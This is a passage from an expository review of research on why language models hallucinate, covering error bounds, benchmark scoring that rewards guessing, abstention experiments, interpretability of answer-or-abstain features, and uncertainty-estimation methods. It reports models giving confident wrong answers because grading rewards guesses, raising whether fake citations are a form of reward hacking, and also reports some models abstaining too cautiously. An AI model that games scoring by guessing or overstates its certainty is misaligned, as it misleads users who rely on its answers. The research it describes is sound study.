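Theorem 1 states the result:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The probability that the model writes an error |
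| err_iiv | The judge's error rate on the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") |
| \|V\|/\|E\| | The number of valid answers divided by the number of errors, usually small when there are many ways to be wrong |
| δ | Miscalibration: the difference between how often the model and the data produce answers that the judge accepts |

The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes an accepted error at least twice as often as the test includes it, which is the source of the factor of 2.

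Any valid answers that the judge rejects are in the group to which the model assigns low probability. A calibrated model gives this group the same total probability as the data do. The group contains at most |V| valid answers, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for a probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the group's probability must fall on errors.

Suppose the only question is one person's birthday, the data always give the right date, and the model has learned nothing about that date. The model then gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the judge's threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date and is wrong on the valid half of the test. With err_iiv at 0.5 and δ at 0, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

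A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. The theorem allows this because the model would always abstain while the data always give a date, which makes δ equal to 1. So the theorem shows that a model must either make errors or be miscalibrated when it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, but not that hallucination is inevitable.

Log loss pushes base models towards calibration. It also pushes δ towards zero, because if δ were not zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the accepted answers together would reduce the loss. Post-training can reduce errors by making a model less calibrated in this sense, and Kalai and colleagues think it should.

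### Facts that appear only once

No judge could do well on arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where knowing other people's dates gives no clue to a given person's. By Theorem 3, a base model's error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear once, the model should give wrong dates at least about 20% of the time.

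A model could memorise the facts that appear only once in its training data and get them right, but the number of these facts is a clue to how many others are missing. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be of a new species. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

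err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the number of facts that appear in only one of them, divided by N, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is 19% with a billion examples and 7.7% with a million.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this from the fact that training cannot depend on the answer to a question that never appeared in the data. The proof can therefore treat the answer as if it were picked at random after training, in which case no judge can do better than chance on it. The supplement also describes a calibrated model that nearly reaches the minimum by memorising every fact it has seen and guessing at random about the rest.

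In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. They also deliberately miscalibrated a model by giving extra weight to 312 (about 6%) of its training examples. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases, which the δ in the bound allows.

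The bound is only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues note that most book and article titles appear in many places, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet language models are notorious for inventing references. They suggest this happens because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

### What carries over to the effects of actions

The theorem about facts seen once assumes that each answer is independent of the others, but the effects of actions are often related. For example, records of past fuel taxes help predict the effects of the next one. The number of actions that appear once in the training data therefore does not set a minimum error rate for unseen actions.

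Some effects, like birthdays, are hard to infer from other cases. If drug B harms older patients because of a quirk of its chemistry that nobody has described, records of other drugs may be of little use in predicting that harm.

Theorem 1 is more general because it applies regardless of why a model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But it gives no useful minimum for a yes-or-no question, such as whether drug B would cure most patients over 65. Such a question has one valid answer and one error, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the minimum falls to zero or below.

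Kalai and colleagues give another bound for questions with one right answer among C options. The error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest error rate that any model of the same type could achieve when judging whether answers are correct. Their example is the trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two. After "He lost it and was completely out of" or the same words beginning with "She", the model uses only the words "out of", so it cannot choose correctly between "his mind" and "her mind" more than half the time. A model of the invented hospital's patients has the same problem if nobody recorded their fitness.

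The theorems also assume that users ask the same questions, in the same proportions, as those answered in the training data. A question about an unseen action breaks this assumption because the training data do not contain its answer. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when the assumption fails, though they do not prove it.

### How grading rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to abstain instead of inventing an answer, and newer models do hallucinate less. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages abstaining. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A wrong guess therefore scores no worse than abstaining, and a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score.

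One review of ten influential tests found that only WildBench gives even slight credit for admitting uncertainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes four other tests for the same reason, but notes that the incentive to guess is stronger for multiple-choice questions, where a random guess has a real chance of being right, than for open questions, where it will almost always be wrong.

Many tests also use language models as graders. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, which further rewards invented answers.

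Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how accuracy can reward the less reliable model:

| Kalai and colleagues' results | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were prompted to always guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

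As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and an abstention 0.75. A model should then answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Giving 0 for an abstention and taking 3 points off for an error creates the same incentive. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is above 0.75.

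| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering, usual grading (abstaining earns 0) | Abstaining earns 0.75 | Errors cost 3 (abstaining earns 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60, so answer | 0.60, so abstain | −0.60, so abstain |
| 90% | 0.90, so answer | 0.90, so answer | 0.60, so answer |

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether stating the rule would make a method for reducing hallucinations look better. In this method, a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. They applied it to four leading models in February 2026, again using SimpleQA.

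| Average score, without the method → with it | Usual grading, no rule stated | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method reduced errors, but under usual grading a developer would still have a reason to reject it. Under the stated rule, it helped every model. The models also abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the method, all four would have scored higher at thresholds of 75% and 90% by abstaining on every question.

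This shows that grading can favour a model that guesses more, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from grading and how much from lack of knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes without separating them experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response differs.

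Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. A doctor asking about drug B will not say how many points a wrong answer loses, so an assistant would still have to judge the stakes. Their scoring also has no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 50%", which may be the most useful reply to a question about an unseen action.

### Whether models obey stated penalties

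Several experiments with open rubrics, which state the penalty for a wrong answer, suggest that models adjust badly to the stakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that they would lose a set number of points, from 0.1 to 100, for each wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, including questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test on which they were often wrong. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

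The models' stated confidence contained information that they did not use when deciding whether to answer. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini averaged −0.54 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. It would have scored −0.09 if the researchers had discarded every answer for which its stated confidence was below the right threshold. All ten models would have improved, but none would have reached zero, the score for always abstaining, because their stated confidence was also badly calibrated.

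Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, also found that 11 leading models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong. They attribute this to the common practice of rewarding right answers during reinforcement learning without penalising wrong ones.

To test this, Mohamadi and colleagues added penalties for wrong answers to the training itself. A small model trained on logic puzzles without a penalty gave wrong answers about 15% of the time. With a penalty of 1 point, the error rate fell below 2%, and the model abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything. On harder mathematics problems, a penalty of 10 reduced another model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems.

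Other experiments found that prompts affect how often models abstain, but that models don't follow the stated scores or thresholds correctly. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) is an earlier test that gave models explicit points for right answers, errors and refusals. Leading models refused more as the penalty for errors grew, but their choices did not maximise the expected score. Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that GPT-4o was too cautious, abstaining half the time at a stated threshold of about 46% even when its calibrated confidence was 80%. According to Moon, *I-CALM* (2026) found that models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors.

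Moon's experiment shows why a high abstention rate can be misleading. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models using Kalai and colleagues' wording. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it or left it unchanged. The models were responding to the words "I abstain" and almost not at all to the threshold.

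Without the extra line, models made inconsistent decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions, abstaining at one threshold but answering at a stricter one. Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a measure where 1 means perfect use of the threshold and 0 means ignoring it.

These models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more at higher thresholds. Size may explain part of this difference, but it cannot explain all of it, because some of the models that ignored penalties in the other tests were also large. The questions and exact prompts also differed.

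At least one prominent set of rankings now penalizes errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual knowledge and subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong. This is a good result for known facts, but the test does not measure whether the model would abstain on a question about an unseen action.

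### Features that recognise a name

Researchers have begun to find the parts of a network that influence whether it answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features, many of which match something a person can recognise. They asked Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong.

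Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. "LeBron James" activated a known-name feature, while the invented player "Wilson Brown" activated an unknown-name feature. The same features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features directly. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma model made it decline nearly every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The features came from the base model but controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training probably reused a distinction the model had learned from ordinary text.

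Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, has a related mechanism. When a user asks a question, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name is unfamiliar, so the "I can't answer" features stay active and the model declines to answer. If the user asks about Michael Jordan, the features for his name suppress them and the model answers "Basketball".

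The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a plausible but wrong answer, a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had activated the familiar-name features, which partly suppressed the refusal. The model declined to answer when researchers weakened those features, but this took unusually strong interventions, and some other interventions did not work as expected, so these features explain only part of the behaviour.

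A question about an unseen action could easily cause the same error. Iceland, cars and auctions are all familiar, so features that respond to familiar subjects might suppress a refusal even though the combination is new. None of these experiments tested such combinations.

### A late correction

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision itself, before the model has written a single word. They divided the possible first tokens into those that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", and all the rest. Their margin is a difference between two of the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities:

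margin = highest score of any token that begins an answer − highest score of any token that begins an abstention

If the margin is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on a question with no answer, so the most likely answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as the most likely abstaining token.

They measured the margin in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. Some questions had no definitive answer, some asked about a passage that did not contain the answer, and some required several documents, one of which was missing. The sign of the margin matched what the models then did 97.6% of the time.

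The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913, so the models' internal activity carried information about whether they could answer. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. The components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers. Those that promote abstaining are concentrated in later layers, and their effect is often too weak to outweigh the earlier ones. The paper therefore describes hallucination on such questions as a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

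The margin only partly separates answerable from unanswerable questions. An AUROC of 0.811 means that in about 19% of pairs containing one of each, the margin favours answering more strongly for the unanswerable question. The models also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the questions they could have answered. Strengthening the abstention components reduced unwarranted answers from 30% to 20% of unanswerable questions, but it raised unwarranted abstentions from 32% to 42% of answerable ones. Much of the intervention's effect was to make the models more cautious on both kinds of question.

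Another experiment gives better evidence for the control explanation. A small classifier that took each component's contribution as a separate input was right on 81% of questions, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin, and it cut unwarranted abstentions to 13%. The networks therefore contained information that they did not fully use in their final scores. The results cover only questions that have no answer, or none in the text provided. Many questions about unseen actions could be answered by someone with enough knowledge of mechanisms, and the results do not cover wrong answers to those.

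## Methods for estimating uncertainty and their limits

When a model fills in a missing outcome with a single number, that number does not show that other models fit the same records but predict a different outcome. Researchers can look for this uncertainty without relying on the model's reported confidence by comparing several models, comparing repeated answers from one model, counting errors on past cases, or measuring how far an input lies from the training data.

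### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task. They usually share an architecture and differ in their random starting weights or in the sample of records each one learns from. If the members disagree about a case, the training data probably don't determine the answer.

To measure the disagreement, researchers use entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the entropy is

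H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50%, 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%, and zero when the outcome is certain. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the standard way to split an ensemble's uncertainty:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement

Researchers usually interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. The table applies the formula to four ensembles. The last two predict whether drug B would cure a patient over 65 at the invented hospital.

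| Members' predictions | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half say 1%, half say 99% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Hospital: all assume equal differences and say 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Hospital: four different assumptions, giving 40%, 50%, 53% and 65% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The first two ensembles have the same average prediction, but only the split shows that the second's members make conflicting predictions. For a question about a fair coin, the first pattern is correct.

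The third ensemble produces the same numbers as the first, although nobody has given drug B to an older patient. Its members agree because they share an assumption, and adding more members of the same kind would not change that. A pessimistic planner that used disagreement among the members to set its penalty would therefore apply no penalty.

Ensemble members with different assumptions predict different cure rates, here from 40% to 65%. Their disagreement is only 0.02 bits because most of the uncertainty about any one patient comes from chance, so the range is more informative here than the entropy. The true cure rate may still lie outside that range.

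More data can make the problem worse. Suppose each member of the ensemble assumes equal differences and learns from a different random resample of the hospital's patients. With 100 patients in each recorded cell, the members' predictions for the empty cell have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. With 10,000, it falls to about 0.8 points, which suggests high confidence even though the empty cell still has no patients.

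Li and colleagues make the same argument in general terms and illustrate it with images. They trained the last layer of a network to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Bayesian method that, like an ensemble, represents many possible models. As they added training images, these models became more alike, and the method got worse at detecting images of anything else, its performance approaching that of a single model.

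Neural networks with different starting weights often extrapolate differently, which makes ensembles useful in practice. But as inputs become less familiar, networks also tend to drift towards the constant prediction that best fits the training data, which is the same for every member of the ensemble. The members could therefore agree most closely on some of the inputs least like their training data.

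### Semantic entropy

Training several large language models is expensive, so researchers more often ask one model the same question several times. The best-known method comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*:

1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten for most of their tests.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge.
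3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times what would happen to traffic if Iceland auctioned car permits. The model predicts six times, in different words, that traffic would fall, three times that it would stay the same and once that it would rise. The semantic entropy of these answers is 1.30 bits. If the model predicted all ten times that traffic would fall, the entropy would be zero, however much the wording varied.

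Semantic entropy detects wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that another random draw would have produced a different answer. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. Across 30 combinations of tasks and older models, such as Llama 2, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the probabilities of the exact wordings.

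Grouping answers by meaning can produce errors. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, so it reported uncertainty where there was none. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, note that the usual way of forming groups can give different results depending on the order of the answers.

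A more serious limit is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method, semantic entropy, is not meant for such errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each question and separated the errors that a model always repeated from those that varied. On four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 for varying errors but 0.36–0.54 for repeated ones.

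The figures are low almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for their lack of variation. More worryingly, they found that across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If this trend continues, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of errors.

Comparisons from 2026 often rank semantic entropy among the best methods, but its accuracy depends heavily on the questions. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) found it among the most consistent methods for models that process audio, but its ranking was less stable on tests of trustworthiness. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that methods of this kind did best on long answers from 12 models that process images. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026),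 semantic entropy with the same small model had an AUROC of 0.77 on one set of questions and 0.54 on another. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat with confidence.

Agreement between sampled answers is least informative when a model's confidence seems high. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which two small models gave a probability of at least 95%. Among these, agreement between ten samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.535 in one model and 0.516 in the other, which is close to chance. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that a model repeats every time are wrong.

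Larger commercial models have the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) put 48 difficult science questions to three Claude models, ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent and the worst calibrated. It scored at least 0.8 for consistency on 88% of the questions, and about 36% of those answers were wrong. The sample is small, and the paper calls this part exploratory.

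### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

The closest test to an unseen action uses words that a document defines in a special way. In one contract, "Trademarks" means only the names on an attached list, so a distributor does not have to report misuse of a similar name that is not listed. A model that sees the reporting clause without the definition reads the word in its usual sense and gives the wrong answer. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) wrote hundreds of such questions using an invented vocabulary and withheld the definitions.

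| Errors without the definition, from Wu and Xiao | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common words with a new meaning | 44% | 37% |
| Invented words | 25% | 13% |
| Words with their usual meaning | 15% | 4% |

Both models made more mistakes on common words with a new meaning than on words they could never have seen. Wu and Xiao then sampled ten more answers to each question from DeepSeek V4 Flash. In 41% of the cases where its first answer was wrong, all ten samples repeated the mistake. On the common words with a new meaning, disagreement between samples had an AUROC of only 0.56 for detecting wrong answers. The model's overall accuracy rose from 70% to 97% when it was shown the definitions, but only to 71% when it used definitions it had written from its own knowledge.

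Unseen actions can cause the same kind of error. If drug B harms older patients in a way that nobody has described, a model will probably extrapolate from younger patients and reach the same wrong conclusion every time. Its semantic entropy will be low because nothing in its training data suggests another answer.

Comparing different companies' models can help, but it is a much weaker check when none of them has seen the fact that decides the question. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5 14B always made. On Wu and Xiao's questions, however, DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 78% of those that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors had been independent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Wu and Xiao counted any wrong answer from either model.

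### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to produce a range with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose the hospital has a model that predicts how many days a patient will take to recover. It also has records of 99 patients that it did not use for training. To get a range that contains the true number of days 90% of the time, it can do the following:

1. Predict the recovery time of each of the 99 patients and note the size of the error.
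2. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 6 days.
3. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus 6 days.

If the new patient comes from the same pool as the other 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however bad the model is, because a bad model gets a wide range.

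The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the 100 patients were equally likely to arrive in any order. A patient over 65 on drug B breaks this condition, because the hospital's usual process never gives drug B to anyone over 65. The method would still report plus or minus 6 days, but the 90% guarantee would not apply to that patient.

A weighted version of the method allows for a change in conditions. It weights each past patient by how much more common such patients are under the new conditions than under the old ones. The new patient also gets a weight, and because that patient's error is not yet known, the method treats it as infinite. The range must be wide enough to cover errors that carry 90% of the total weight.

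Suppose the hospital now wants ranges only for patients over 65 on drug B. Everyone else among the past patients gets a weight of zero. The result depends on how many past patients were over 65 and took drug B:

| Past patients over 65 on drug B | Share of the weight on the unknown error | Half-width of the 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | The 90th smallest of their errors |
| 9 | 10% | The largest of their errors |
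| 4 | 20% | Infinite |
| 0 | 100% | Infinite |

With four such patients, the known errors have only 80% of the weight, so no finite range can reach 90%. With none, the old and new conditions do not overlap, and the unknown error has all the weight.

An infinite range is the correct answer because the hospital's records fit every possible outcome for older patients on drug B equally well. A finite range would rule out some outcomes without evidence. For a yes-or-no outcome, the equivalent answer is "cured or not cured".

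The hospital can get a narrower range by assuming, for instance, that drug B shortens recovery by the same number of days at every age. The range is then only as reliable as that assumption. Analysts can also make such an assumption without noticing. They usually have to estimate the weights, and a smooth formula for the chance of receiving drug B will give older patients a small chance instead of zero. This makes the weights finite and may make the range finite too.

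A similar method can tell a language model when to abstain. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, start with any uncertainty score, such as semantic entropy, and a set of questions with known answers. For each possible cut-off, they count the errors among the answers that the model would still give. They then calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, for example:

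upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(1/γ) ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of answers given, and γ is the largest acceptable chance that the true error rate exceeds the bound. With γ at 5%, the bound is 9.5% if 4% of 500 answers are wrong, and 16.2% if 4% of 100 answers are wrong. The system adopts the most permissive cut-off whose bound is within the user's limit, and if no cut-off qualifies, it reports that the limit cannot be met. The proof requires choosing the candidate cut-offs in advance and dividing γ among them. The algorithm printed in the paper does neither, so the proof does not cover it.

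This guarantee needs exchangeability too. To certify answers about unseen actions, someone would need a representative set of questions about such actions, with known outcomes. The nearest substitute is a set of questions about actions that people tried after the model's training data ended. But people mostly try what they expect to work, so this set would contain few actions they had good reason to avoid.

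### Out-of-distribution detection

Another approach is to flag unusual inputs before relying on the model's answer. An out-of-distribution detector scores each input and flags those whose scores pass a threshold. Some detectors base the score on the model's uncertainty about which answer to give. Others compare the network's representation of the input with its representations of the training examples.

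Li and colleagues argue that neither kind of score measures whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. A common feature-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537 for distinguishing the dog images from images of the three training classes. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped.

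Detectors based on uncertainty fail for a different reason. A classifier may be uncertain how to label a photograph that contains both a desk and a lamp, even though its training data are full of such photographs. It may also assign high confidence to an unfamiliar object that happens to have the features it associates with one label. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds that let through 95% of familiar images. On average, the uncertainty-based detectors also let through more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

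Training a network on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps it detect later ones only if they resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and to put everything else in a third class, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class. The network put bottles and cans in the third class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there. Another method trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of images from outside its main training set. This improved detection of unfamiliar inputs on most tests but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the network should have been able to classify.

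A model that estimates how probable an input is under the training data cannot, by itself, determine how likely the input is to have come from elsewhere. That also depends on how often other sources produce such inputs, which the model does not estimate. Li and colleagues show that improving such a model can make it worse at detecting inputs from outside the training data.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not show whether an answer is right. A model can correctly predict what happens when a new cup is dropped from a window, although the question is unfamiliar. A question about drug B in patients under 65 is familiar, since the hospital has 100 such records, but confounding would make a model trained on them overstate the cure rate.

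Wu and Xiao's results suggest that the second kind of case is common in language. A detector would have flagged the invented words first, because they were the least familiar, but the models made more errors on ordinary words. A detector that checks only the text may not flag an unseen action described in everyday terms.

### When detection can be learned

Theorists have asked whether a detector trained only on familiar inputs can learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training data, can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the problem allows.

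Without restrictions, a model cannot learn to reliably distinguish inputs from familiar and unfamiliar sources. Both kinds of source may produce some of the same inputs, and the best way to treat those inputs depends on how often each source produces them, but the training data contain no information about the unfamiliar source.

Fang and colleagues then consider the easier case in which the two sources never produce the same input. Detection is still not learnable for detectors of limited flexibility that can accept infinitely many inputs, which include ordinary neural networks. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that greater flexibility does not help.

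Suppose the records for the motor in the earlier example contain 1,000 different speeds between 0 and 10. The unfamiliar speeds might all lie in one gap between neighbouring recorded speeds. A detector that accepts only recorded speeds will wrongly flag almost every familiar speed it is tested on, while one that fills in the gaps might accept every unfamiliar speed. More records make the gaps smaller, but nobody can tell when they are small enough.

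Some additional knowledge makes detection possible. The table gives the main results from Garov and Chaudhuri, all for cases where the familiar and unfamiliar sources never produce the same input.

| What else the designer knows | Learnable? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | |
| The two sources are at least a certain distance apart | Yes | Accept inputs within that distance of a training example |
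| The probability density of one source cannot change faster than a certain rate | Yes | Accept inputs very close to training examples, or in regions where they are dense |
| The familiar region is convex, so it contains every point between any two of its points | No, with two or more dimensions | |
| The familiar region is convex and the familiar inputs have a continuous distribution | Yes | Accept inputs that lie between training examples |

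"Yes" means that the detector will succeed with enough data, though it may be impossible to know in advance how much is enough. In the second and third rows, the amount needed can be limited in advance if the size of the familiar region also has a known maximum.

Fang and colleagues describe other conditions under which a model can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. If the number of possible inputs is finite, a sufficiently flexible detector can learn which ones occur. The hospital's table meets this condition because it has only four cells, and the empty one is easy to see. But when records contain many features, a detector that looked for exact matches would flag nearly every new patient. Detection is also learnable when there are only a few possible training distributions and, for each one, a single detector works well against every unfamiliar source that might occur with it.

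All these conditions are assumptions about inputs the designer has not seen, and they can be false. If the hospital's detector accepts only cases that lie between recorded ones, it will correctly flag an 80-year-old on drug B. But it will accept a 40-year-old man on the treatment in Zhu and colleagues' example, because the records include younger and older men, even though they include nobody between 35 and 45.

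Garov and Chaudhuri point out that detectors often work reasonably well on standard tests, and suggest that real data may have some of these helpful properties. The theorems rule out a detector that works everywhere, but one could still work in a hospital whose staff know which combinations of patients and treatments are possible.

### A video model with calibrated uncertainty

For world models, knowing which parts of a predicted video to distrust is more useful than a single warning about the whole video. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents C3, a robot video model that also outputs a map of its confidence. A second network takes the video model's internal activity and the robot's commands as input. For each small part of each frame, it estimates the probability that the prediction is within a chosen distance of what the camera will show.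 Mei and colleagues trained this second network with strictly proper scoring rules, including log loss.

In one example, the robot reaches for a pot, and the model's video shows a green object appearing in the gripper from nowhere. The confidence map marks that area in red. It does the same when the video shows the robot picking up a carrot that was not there.

The confidence estimates were fairly well calibrated. On held-out recordings from DROID, a varied set of robot data, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage points. The estimates were weaker at separating good predictions from bad ones. In the main comparison, C3's confidence had a correlation of −0.36 with the size of the error (−1 would be ideal). Generating several videos and measuring how much they varied did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.42 (1 would be ideal), but took several times as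 much computing. A more flexible version of C3, which lets the user choose the permitted distance, had a correlation of only −0.17.

To test the model on unfamiliar inputs, Mei and colleagues recorded 50 sequences with a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. They changed one thing in each group of ten: the background, the lighting, the amount of clutter, the object to pick up, or the look of the gripper (by attaching, for example, a towel or a soft toy). The model's videos got visibly worse, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still only about 10 points. The confidence maps also marked many of the areas the model got wrong, such as areas it had recoloured to match ordinary lighting.

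This result is encouraging because calibration often fails under such changes. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee applies only within the training distribution, so the result depends on how similar the new scenes were to the training data. They also describe the result as out-of-distribution detection but do not report how well the confidence scores distinguished unfamiliar recordings from familiar ones.

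The average gap may hide errors in the parts of a video that matter most. Most of a typical video is easy to predict because the table and the wall do not move. A model could be well calibrated across the whole video and still be too confident about the few parts that show whether the gripper has grasped the fruit.

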